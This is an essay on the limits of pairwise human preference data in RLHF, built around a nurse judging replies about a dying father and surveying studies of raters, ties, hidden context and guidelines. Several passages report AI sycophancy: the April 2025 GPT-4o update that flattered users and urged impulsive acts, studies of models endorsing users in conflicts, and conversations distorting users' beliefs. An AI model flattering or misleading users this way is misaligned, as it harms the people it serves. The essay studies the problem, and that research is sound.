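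Praise was an even less reliable guide. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found users thanking models for going along with improper requests. Other follow-ups have nothing to do with the previous answer, as when someone gets a draft email and then asks for 27 times 4. The training method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives such unrelated messages almost no weight, but it can't detect whether a user's satisfaction was justified.

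### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced that problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. It released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. The company believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

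Automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they couldn't quite say what was wrong. They were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery in the hands-on testing. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

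The testers' unease is an example of the knowledge Polanyi described, and it was a better guide than the reactions of users who knew their own circumstances. But this is one case that the company reconstructed afterwards. We can't tell from it how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, or how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Experiments suggest that people reward flattery without noticing its effects. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either endorsed their behavior or did not. Those who talked to the flattering model rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to make amends.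 According to Stanford University (2026), participants considered the two kinds of model equally objective. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and find that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

The live experiment measured participants' intentions, not whether they actually apologized. It also used deliberately ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may well have been in the right. But each of them knew far more about their conflict than any hired rater could, and that knowledge didn't protect them from a one-sided answer.

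Training may help people notice what they otherwise miss. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied GPT-5.6's replies to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. When told to answer as a friend, the model more often endorsed the poster's view of events, and when told to answer as a therapist, it more often offered another way of seeing them. Lay raters spotted only 60 per cent of the endorsements that clinically trained raters identified, and found the two styles about equally helpful. The lay raters had not written the posts themselves, so the result is evidence against relying on untrained hired raters at least as much as against relying on users.

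Two AI judges with a written rubric agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters, so this part of the raters' skill could be put into words. The study doesn't show that endorsement harmed anyone, and sometimes a poster's boss is unfair.

Time is the other difficulty. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for Claude conversations in which the model might distort a user's beliefs or take over their value judgments or decisions. Severe cases of the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated interactions, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

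Ratings fell well below average in conversations where users showed signs of having acted on the model's words or adopted its value judgments, and these users often expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't learned that the beliefs were false. A rating can reflect a bad outcome only if the user learns of it and returns to report it. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

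A reward model needn't copy this bias in full. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such behavior, then selected replies with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting more strongly for high scores changed the share of harmful replies little, which is a better result than the raw ratings would suggest.

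### What a longer prompt cannot supply

A developer can restore some of the missing situation by adding facts to the prompt, such as the father's diagnosis and medicines. The nurse would then judge replies for this father instead of one she had imagined. She might still disagree with the emergency nurse, but not because they had pictured different patients.

But someone has to decide which facts to include, and in a sickroom that is part of the nurse's skill. In the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, AI models chose the questions before any rater took part. A nurse might notice that the daughter glances at her brother before answering, and ask which of them has been giving their father his tablets. Their answer depends on how she asks and whether they trust her. Nobody could write this exchange into the prompt beforehand, because it hasn't happened yet.

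She is also responsible for what she says. If she tells the family to stop pressing him to eat and he seems worse the next morning, they will phone her, and she will have to decide whether to change her advice. A rater with the complete medical file still just picks one of two finished replies and goes on to the next pair. OpenAI's testers could talk with the model at length, but none of them was looking after a patient.

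Sharma and colleagues suggest training on users' long-term outcomes, so the data would at least reflect what happened after the conversation. To capture the nurse's own skill, a developer would need to record her having the conversation herself, including what she says after a first attempt goes badly.

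## What a forced choice between two answers records

A preference comparison captures far less than a recording of the nurse's conversation would. Even if the nurse knew everything about the father and his family, the developer would learn only what she could express by choosing one of two answers, and the reward model would learn only what its formula can extract from many such choices.

### The pair limits what a rater can show

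The nurse can express a preference only about something that differs between the two answers. If both answers about the father open with sympathy, her choice doesn't show whether she values sympathy. She also can't reward a question about his illness if neither answer includes one. Whoever generates the answers therefore determines, usually without meaning to, which parts of her judgment the dataset can record.

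*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automatically lists the differences between paired answers. The paper calls a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the paired answers. If both answers in every pair reflected secular values, for instance, the dataset couldn't show whether raters would have preferred answers that reflected traditional values. A feature is an expressed preference if it predicts which answer people chose.

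The tool converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for any one pair. Because the network can use so few at a time, each feature tends to correspond to something a person would recognize.

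Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the description only if the results correlate with the feature. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. Only this last step uses people's choices, so a developer could run the earlier steps before paying any raters.

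Movva and colleagues applied the tool to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In two of them, PRISM and Community Alignment, raters received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model, which was prompted for four answers with diverse values, and they differed in substance, such as whether they discussed social justice or offered practical steps. A rater with firm views on social justice could express them much more easily in Community Alignment than in PRISM.

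People's choices also varied between datasets. The table shows how much some of the features changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early data) | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
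| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

The first row is relevant to the father's case because raters in Anthropic's data tended to prefer immediate advice over clarifying questions like the one about his illness. That tendency is an average over many kinds of prompt, some of which needed no clarification, so nurses judging medical questions might well show the opposite preference. But developers often mix preference datasets, and if one combined the nurses' comparisons with Anthropic's, the two would train the reward model toward conflicting preferences.

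The sustainability result shows how a feature can predict choices without being the reason for them. About three quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain their choices. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to give a lower score to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when the user wants to know about it.

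Voters on Arena tended to prefer answers that didn't refuse, so they often chose one that complied with a toxic request. These labels accurately recorded what the voters wanted. Movva and colleagues overruled the voters by reversing up to 1,000 of the labels, then retrained a reward model. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would score 25, and its other abilities stayed about the same.

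The features account for much of what a reward model learns. They averaged 0.672 on a measure of prediction where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, while a reward model trained on the full texts averaged 0.766. Movva and colleagues report that the features achieve 67 per cent of the reward model's gain over chance, though the two averages alone imply about 65 per cent.

The two-thirds figure is only a rough guide to the articulability gap. The regression used the features' numerical values, not their descriptions, and on average only about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset had a description that passed the check, so the share of the raters' judgment that can be put into words may be smaller than two thirds. The remaining third may include judgments like the nurse's, but also ordinary patterns that the tool missed.

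### At most one bit

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two replies conveys at most one bit, so a thousand comparisons by a nurse contain at most 1,000 bits of the nurse's judgment, slightly less than a text message can hold. A choice conveys less when the outcome is predictable. If nine nurses in ten would choose the same reply, one more nurse's choice carries about 0.47 bits on average. All other information in the dataset comes from whoever wrote the prompts and from the model that wrote the answers.

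A modest number of choices may still be enough to indicate which of the things a language model already represents matter to the nurse. The backflipping robot needed only 900 comparisons, and a language model starts with far more knowledge than the robot did, including a good deal about kindness and medicine.

The limit matters more for what she can say about a particular pair. She makes the same mark whether she finds one reply slightly better or so much better that the other should never reach a user. She also makes that mark if she thinks both replies are dangerous, or that one is right for a dying man and the other for a man with an infection.

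She may also be unable to rank the replies even though they aren't equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", and argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that this is a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Suppose one reply is honest about death, the other gives the family practical things to do tonight, and the nurse can't say which is better. A colleague then fixes a clumsy phrase in the honest reply. The new version is clearly better than the old one, but the nurse still can't say it's better than the practical reply. If the first two replies had been equal, even a tiny improvement should have made the honest reply better than the practical one.

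A reward model can't represent this, because either two scores are equal or one is higher. If it scores the two original replies equally and the corrected reply above its original version, it must also score the corrected reply above the practical one. Some philosophers, including John Broome, think such cases come from vagueness in the word "better" and not from a fourth relation. On either view, a forced choice makes the nurse rank replies she has no basis for ranking.

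### What a split vote can mean

Adding raters doesn't solve this problem if each still has to choose. Suppose 100 raters split evenly between two replies. They may all have weak preferences that change from day to day. They may belong to two camps of 50, each sure of its view. Or they may all have no preference and pick at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a developer can't distinguish these situations using anonymous forced choices, however many it collects.

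They describe the responses to a pair with three numbers. The first, μ, is the share who choose the first reply minus the share who choose the second. The second, τ, measures lasting disagreement between people, and the third, α, is the share of responses that express no real preference. Forced choices reveal only μ. The other two can take any values of zero or more for which

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

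If 60 per cent choose the first reply, μ is 0.2 and α could be as high as 0.8. In that case, only 20 per cent of responses would express a preference, all for the first reply, and half of the remaining 80 per cent would be for it by chance. Two-thirds of the majority could therefore come from people with no preference.

When raters split evenly between two answers, developers can learn more about why by asking each rater the same question twice. If the raters form two groups with settled preferences, different raters disagree half the time, but each rater gives the same answer both times. If preferences waver or don't exist, a rater contradicts herself as often as she contradicts anyone else. Letting raters abstain then distinguishes wavering preferences from absent ones. Developers can average out wavering preferences, offer groups with settled preferences different answers, and ask for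 more information where nobody has a preference.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, and they assume that a person's two answers are independent. But someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it and appear more settled than she is. They also assume that people without a preference choose at random, but real raters might pick the longer reply. Lasting disagreement can also occur between people who share the same values. The hospice nurse and the emergency nurse in the earlier example would appear to have settled, opposing preferences, although they agree on what each kind of patient needs.

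### Ties and votes for neither

Arena's website lets visitors declare a draw, and they do so in about 30 to 40 per cent of votes. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are about equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions of later votes, including draws, 1 to 3 per cent more accurate. The gap between two models' ratings had almost no connection with how often they drew. In a sample labelled by GPT-4.1, draws were about 37 per cent more likely on very easy questions and 35 per cent more likely on highly objective ones. For example, two models that both name the capital of France correctly will probably draw, even if one is much better at harder questions.

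A draw can also mean that both answers failed. Arena has let visitors record this separately since April 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on models that never changed. In about 17 per cent of these votes, visitors judged both answers bad. For the same pair of models, this share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model won as often at the end of the period as at the beginning.

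People's standards apparently rose as AI models improved. The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address, so a changing mix of visitors can't explain all of it. Chen and colleagues controlled for labels of difficulty and subject, but they had no access to the text of the prompts, and people may have asked harder questions in ways the labels missed.

This is a reason to use comparisons in RLHF, but it also shows what they leave out. A developer can combine choices from 2023 and 2024 more safely than verdicts from those years on whether an answer is acceptable. But if Arena had forced visitors to choose, its data would have shown almost nothing of their growing dissatisfaction. Likewise, the nurse might keep choosing the better of two replies for years after she came to think neither was good enough to send to a family.

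Whether a developer needs ties depends on the purpose. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards them when calculating how many votes it takes to tell which of two models people prefer, because a tie doesn't favor either model. In training, ties might help keep a reward model from scoring similar answers too differently, but only if the training method can use them. *TODO* (2024) points out that the usual formula for Direct Preference Optimization doesn't account for ties.

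### Strengths and written reasons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether richer labels make a better reward model. Three to five raters judged most pairs. Each rater chose one of six options, from "the first answer is much better" to "the second answer is much better", or marked both answers as invalid. Raters also wrote a justification. The researchers left out "equally good" because they wanted raters to look harder for small differences.

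The raters who compared the answers also marked each one for helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two answers had the same mark, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases, so comparisons can record differences that separate marks don't.

The researchers then removed most of the disagreement. For each pair they kept only the three most similar judgments. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even these three differed widely, and another 22 per cent for which the average was near zero. A standard measure of agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Many of the discarded judgments were probably careless, but the same filtering would have removed pairs on which the hospice nurse and the emergency nurse disagreed.

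Wang and colleagues used the strength labels by multiplying the training penalty for each comparison by 1, 2 or 3, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". This raised the reward model's score on RewardBench, a widely used test, from 91.5 to 92.7. A different method, which required a wider gap in scores for stronger preferences, did not improve the overall score.

Training on the written reasons lowered the score. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1, while one of the same type trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may be better at working out why one answer is better than at learning this from people's explanations. Polanyi's account would predict this result, but there were only about 6,600 training examples, and raters wrote their reasons without a set format. A more structured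 format might work better.

The reasons people give also carry some information. Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices, and Movva and colleagues had an AI judge compare 5,000 of these explanations with the features that distinguished the two answers (the active features). About 60 per cent matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33 per cent for four inactive features picked at random.

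Later results on preference strength are mixed. In *ResponseRank* (2025), using raters' own labels of a preference as clear or slight improved RewardBench accuracy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Estimating strength from how much raters agreed with each other improved it by 3 points. But agreement is slightly different from strength. Ten nurses might all agree that one reply has a marginally better opening, and split six to four over which of two replies deals safely with an overdose.

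An audit in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) supports using strength labels to predict whether another rater will agree. Multiplying by 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better", which the audit doesn't establish. When a developer wants only a ranking, using strength labels can make it less accurate. In simulations reported in *When Less Is More* (2025), keeping only the direction of each choice recovered the true order more accurately than also using its strength, especially when the answers were noisy.

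### When the formula doesn't fit the choices

Most reward models still learn from plain choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the odds of choosing one answer over another depend only on the difference between their scores. This ties the odds for different pairs together in a way that people's actual choices need not follow. For example, if people choose A over C with odds of 3 to 2, and C over B with the same odds, then under the model the odds of choosing A over B must be 9 to 4, a 69 per cent chance.

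*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no set of scores exactly matches the real probabilities of each choice, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest on average. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more in this average, so the scores depend partly on which answers the developer happened to compare, even if every rater's preferences stay the same.

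Collecting more data doesn't remove the error. In one simulation, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. When the assumption held, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When it didn't hold, the error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 points, and most of what remained would have persisted with unlimited data. The scores stabilized about equally well in both cases, so a developer who watched only the scores would not have noticed the remaining error.

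The assumption is safe if the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come from independent sources. It is doubtful when the chosen answer is an edited version of the rejected one, as in the training pairs Jin and colleagues made from users' corrections.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets and tested them all on general-purpose requests. Accuracy ranged from 74 to 82 per cent. The two datasets that focused on safety did worst, apparently because their pairs contained few of the differences that mattered in the test. (A second reward model supplied the correct answers for this test, so it measured agreement with that model and not with people.)

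### Hidden context

The formula often fails because something that affected the choice is missing from the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information "hidden context". It includes who the rater is, which instructions she followed and what she knew or assumed about the user.

The father's case can show what hidden context does to the scores. Take three new replies to the same nine-word prompt:

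- Reply A tells the family that they can stop pressing him to eat.
- Reply B urges them to have a doctor see him today.
- Reply C asks whether he was already ill and briefly covers both possibilities.

Suppose that in 60 per cent of cases the father is dying and the right order is A, C, B. In the other 40 per cent he has a treatable infection and the right order is B, C, A. Suppose also that every rater knows which case she is judging and never makes a mistake. The reward model receives only the prompt and the replies.

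Across all the cases, A beats C 60 per cent of the time, C beats B 60 per cent of the time, and A beats B 60 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of each pair, the best-fitting scores reproduce each reply's overall rate of winning, which is 60 per cent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B. By symmetry the two gaps between neighboring scores are the same size, d. The predicted chances that A beats C and that A beats B must add up to 0.6 + 0.6, so

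1 / (1 + exp(−d)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−2d)) = 1.2

which gives d ≈ 0.27. The reward model then makes these predictions:

| Comparison | Raters' actual choices | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 60% | 57% |
| C over B | 60% | 57% |
| A over B | 60% | 63% |

The predictions are slightly wrong, as the work of Pukdee and colleagues suggests they would be, but the ranking is a much bigger problem. The reward model ranks A first for every user who types this prompt, although A is the worst of the three replies in 40 per cent of cases. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model toward telling families to stop pressing food on a father who needs antibiotics. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, so a gap as small as 0.27 might shift its behavior only partway, but the shift would be in the same direction for everyone.

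To a developer, these perfect raters would look almost useless, because the average training penalty is 0.675, only slightly below the 0.693 for a model that gives every reply the same score. The developer might conclude that the raters were careless, and then pay for more comparisons or filter out the pairs on which the raters disagreed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this ranking follows a general rule. When every pair is equally common, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats another one. The Borda count is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that Direct Preference Optimization also ranks answers by Borda count.

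A Borda count does not reflect how much is at stake. Suppose that for a dying father replies A, C and B are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and that for a father with an infection B, C and A are worth 4, 3 and 0. On average, C is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 points, B is worth 1.6 and A is worth 1.2. The reward model ranks A first, but A is the worst choice for a family whose situation nobody knows. If A were worth 10 points to a dying man's family, with the other values unchanged, A would be the best choice on average, yet the raters' comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average value from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

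An invented chatbot that advises students on college admissions illustrates how training on pairwise choices can harm a minority of users. Most of its users come from wealthier families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

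Siththaranjan and colleagues also found the effect in real data. Raters had judged half of the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but an ordinary reward model isn't given the criterion. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of a safe answer and a harmful one obtained with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training. The model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 per cent of pairs, the one trained only on the helpfulness data in 52.4 per cent, and the one trained on both in 25.1 per cent.

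Their own method gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, the preference for harmful answers dropped to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. A developer can take a wide range as a sign that something is missing, but can't tell from it which kind of father a particular user has.

If the dataset records who made each choice, a developer can recover that part of the hidden context. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment raters generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but estimated that 18 per cent of raters had the opposite preference. Learning this one preference from up to 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions of their other choices by about 1 per cent.

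For the father, the most direct repair is to put his condition into the prompt. The comparisons then fall into two groups. Raters always prefer A to C and C to B in the first group, and the reverse in the second, so the reward model learns a separate order for each. Without any change in the raters' choices, the training penalty can fall from 0.675 to nearly zero, and the model no longer ranks the worst reply first for anyone. Pitis and colleagues showed experimentally that a real reward model may need extra training before it uses such details properly.

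This repair works only if the model will also be told the father's condition when people use it. Reply C, which asks about his condition, never ranks first in either group because those raters already know the answer. If developers told raters about the father but trained the model on the bare prompt, the raters' choices would train it to give advice for the more likely condition without asking. A rater who saw only the bare prompt, and who weighed the two possibilities by the values above, would choose C over both other replies. So for training a model to answer users who don't say what is wrong, the nurse's comparisons may be more useful if she doesn't know either.

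## How guidelines, time limits and hired raters change the judgment

Whether or not the nurse knows the father's condition, she has to work out what the developer is asking her. The better reply could be the kindest, the most accurate or the least likely to cause harm, and those may be different replies. Developers settle part of this in written guidelines. If the guidelines are detailed and she follows them closely, her choices mostly repeat what their authors could already put into words, and the developer could have given them directly to an AI judge. If the guidelines are loose, she can use everything she knows, but every other rater also decides what "helpful" means.

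### Two sets of instructions from 2022

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The instructions for the final evaluation define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and give examples of each. A helpful answer uses clear language, doesn't ramble and answers the question the user meant to ask. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness take priority over helpfulness. Raters may put helpfulness first only if one answer is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject isn't a high-stakes one such as medicine.

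However, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first when it collected the training data. The same person could therefore judge the same two answers twice, reverse her choice, and follow the instructions both times. These instructions are part of the hidden context because the reward model doesn't receive them as input. The nurse's skill can't determine which rule is right, since that depends on what the company wants its product to do.

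Under the evaluation rules, a nurse rating the original answers A and B about the father would look for false or dangerous advice and find none. The guidelines then suggest that she imagine which answer she would rather receive from a customer assistant, and otherwise use her best judgment. This lets her use her skill, although she might choose differently if she imagined a colleague at the bedside instead.

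Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) deliberately let raters rely largely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The remark that Coyne quotes about intuitions that are "easy to elicit" comes from this paper. The researchers did tell raters that lying isn't helpful. They selected raters by their writing, expecting that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge well. They didn't expect raters to do much fact-checking, and raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

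*Safe RLHF* (2023) tried narrowing the question by having one group of raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, while another group gave a single overall preference. The table shows how often people agreed in all three projects.

| Project | Whose judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Raters who supplied the training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Other raters, hired without a screening test, with each other | 77.3% |
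| Anthropic | Researchers with raters | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters giving one overall preference | 61.7% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters judging helpfulness alone | 69.0% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters judging safety alone | 66.5% |

OpenAI compared raters with one another, while Anthropic compared raters with its researchers, so the difference between their figures doesn't show what effect OpenAI's guidelines had. OpenAI had also chosen its training raters partly because they agreed with its own staff, with a rough cutoff of 75 per cent on rankings.

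The comparison within *Safe RLHF* is better evidence that a narrower question increases agreement. But raters who judge helpfulness and safety separately no longer weigh one against the other, which may be the hardest part of judging a reply about a dying man. The developer sets that balance during training instead.

Guidelines have since become longer, though few outsiders have seen them. Lambert writes that AI companies negotiate intricate guidelines, full of corner cases and priorities, with the firms that supply their raters. He still gives InstructGPT's instructions as the popular example. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

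Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* that the more a preference model emphasized written criteria, the more it lost of the preferences those criteria didn't cover. Emphasizing those other preferences did not make it lose the written criteria. This result concerns models, and human raters may find it easier to follow a rule while still noticing what it leaves out.

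### High agreement without skill

Raters can agree for poor reasons, though developers often treat agreement as a sign of good data. Suppose the guidelines say that medical replies must recommend a doctor, and 95 of 100 raters choose a reply because it follows this rule. Two of those 100 raters picked at random will agree about 90 per cent of the time. Experienced hospice nurses who ignored the rule and thought about the patient's family might agree only 70 per cent of the time, even if they made better choices.

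The raters' choices wouldn't show which method they had used, as with the examiners who privately added up marks. Skill also doesn't easily explain the two InstructGPT figures. OpenAI screened its training raters for how well they spotted sensitive content and answered sensitive requests, yet they agreed with each other less often than the raters who took no test.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a more informative check by dividing their raters into five groups, training reward models on four groups at a time and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 per cent of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on, so they had evidently learned more than a few individuals' quirks. But if all the groups lack some knowledge, a model can lack it too and still predict a new group's choices well. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, three quarters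 were under 35 and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, but the survey doesn't show whether any of them had sat with a dying patient.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method aligned the model with a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers. The group at Anthropic was even smaller. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data.

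### How food inspectors learned to agree

Raters could learn a common standard by working alongside one another, as apprentices do, as well as from written rules. Some of the best evidence that this changes judgments comes from restaurant inspection, where officials apply a long code to kitchens its writers never saw. Ho's *Does peer review work?* gives the example of a rule that requires "adequate spacing" between foods, which leaves each inspector to decide what is adequate.

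In 2014 Ho and the health department of King County, which includes Seattle, began a trial that randomly assigned half of the department's food inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading the inspections and separately scored the same restaurants. Ho reports that they disagreed nearly 60 per cent of the time. According to Ho and Elias's *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (2019), inspectors cited major violations differently even when they agreed about the risk to the food. Two nurses could likewise notice the same flaw in a reply but prefer different replies because they understood the guidelines differently.

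The department used these disagreements to identify the most confusing rules. Inspectors discussed them at weekly meetings, looked at photographs from the field and worked out how to use their discretion. Peer review increased the number of violations they detected by 17 to 19 per cent. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite anything, so scores also varied less among inspectors, though Ho and Elias note that substantial differences remained.

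Inspectors also picked up skills that the code didn't contain. Three mentioned learning from Ray Solis, who had been in the job for 18 years. When he visited a deli, he asked the manager to take the meat slicer apart, because a slicer that looks spotless can be filthy inside. A year earlier, an uncleaned slicer had contributed to a salmonella outbreak. If the manager didn't know how, Solis could show him. The trick is easy to describe once somebody has noticed it, so it fits Collins's idea of relational tacit knowledge. Other things inspectors learned from their partners, such as how to calm an angry restaurant owner, are harder to write down.

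An earlier written checklist had much less effect in the same department. In 2005 the department put about half of its violations on a checklist and left inspectors to recall the rest. According to a Cato Institute research brief, Ho, Sherman and Wyman studied 95,087 inspections from before and after the change, looking only at 15 violations whose definitions had stayed the same. The checklist had no appreciable effect on how often inspectors cited those violations, but making a violation more prominent did.

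This contrast favors learning from colleagues as the explanation, but the peer review program also produced new written standards and training, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer rules. A higher count could also mean that inspectors had become stricter rather than more accurate.

A developer could run a similar program by having pairs of hospice nurses judge the same replies separately and then discuss their disagreements. The dataset would still contain only their choices, but those choices would draw on more than one nurse's experience. However, the nurses might defer to the most senior person in the room, which would raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment.

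### How fast raters work and what they read

Discussion takes time, and developers have reasons to save it. Most of Anthropic's early data came from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, where people worked much faster than on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. But Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, because they could pay by the hour. Some raters pointed out that they could earn less with one type of model because it responded more slowly. Anthropic raised their pay.

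OpenAI saved time by having raters rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, but the rater hasn't made 36 separate decisions. She may have thought hard about which answers were best and worst and hardly at all about whether the fifth was better than the sixth. Unless she marks those two as tied, the dataset still records a preference between them. The comparisons from one ranking were so closely related that shuffling them together as if they were independent made a reward model overfit.

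de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what raters read before choosing. They recruited 300 people online and paid each of them $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs. The 1,000 pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and three people judged each one. The interface blurred the text except near the mouse pointer, so the researchers could see which words each person uncovered and for how long.

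Raters often made up their minds before they finished reading. They read most of the beginning of an answer but skipped more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. They reread some of the text in 54 per cent of cases. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38 per cent of cases and to the rejected one in only 25 per cent, which suggests they were rereading more to confirm a decision than to test it.

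Stopping reading early does little harm if the opening already rules an answer out. But suppose a reply begins warmly and, in its last line, tells the family to double the father's morphine if he seems restless. A rater who stopped before that line would reward the reply. Lambert lists a related problem among the known biases of preference data, which is that the beginning of an answer tends to influence the choice too much.

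People who disagreed about a pair had read the answers more slowly than people who agreed, averaging 338 milliseconds per word against 315, and had gone back and forth between the two answers more often. The most likely explanation is that difficult pairs slow people down and also divide them. Because de Langis and colleagues didn't vary the time available, we can't tell from their results what happens when a company hurries its raters. Having to uncover text with a mouse may also have changed how people read.

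People who agreed reread more, but they read about the same share of the words as people who disagreed (58 and 57 per cent). Even when people agreed, they concentrated on largely different words. Their overlap averaged 0.16, where 1 means identical, only slightly above the 0.13 for people who disagreed. So a shared choice is weak evidence that two raters noticed the same things.

A fast judgment can still be excellent. The chick sexers were fast and accurate, but they were judging something they could see, and experts had checked their work during training. The nurse has had similar training in tone, because families have shown her for years which sentences comfort them. She might reliably notice when a reply's first line has the wrong tone.

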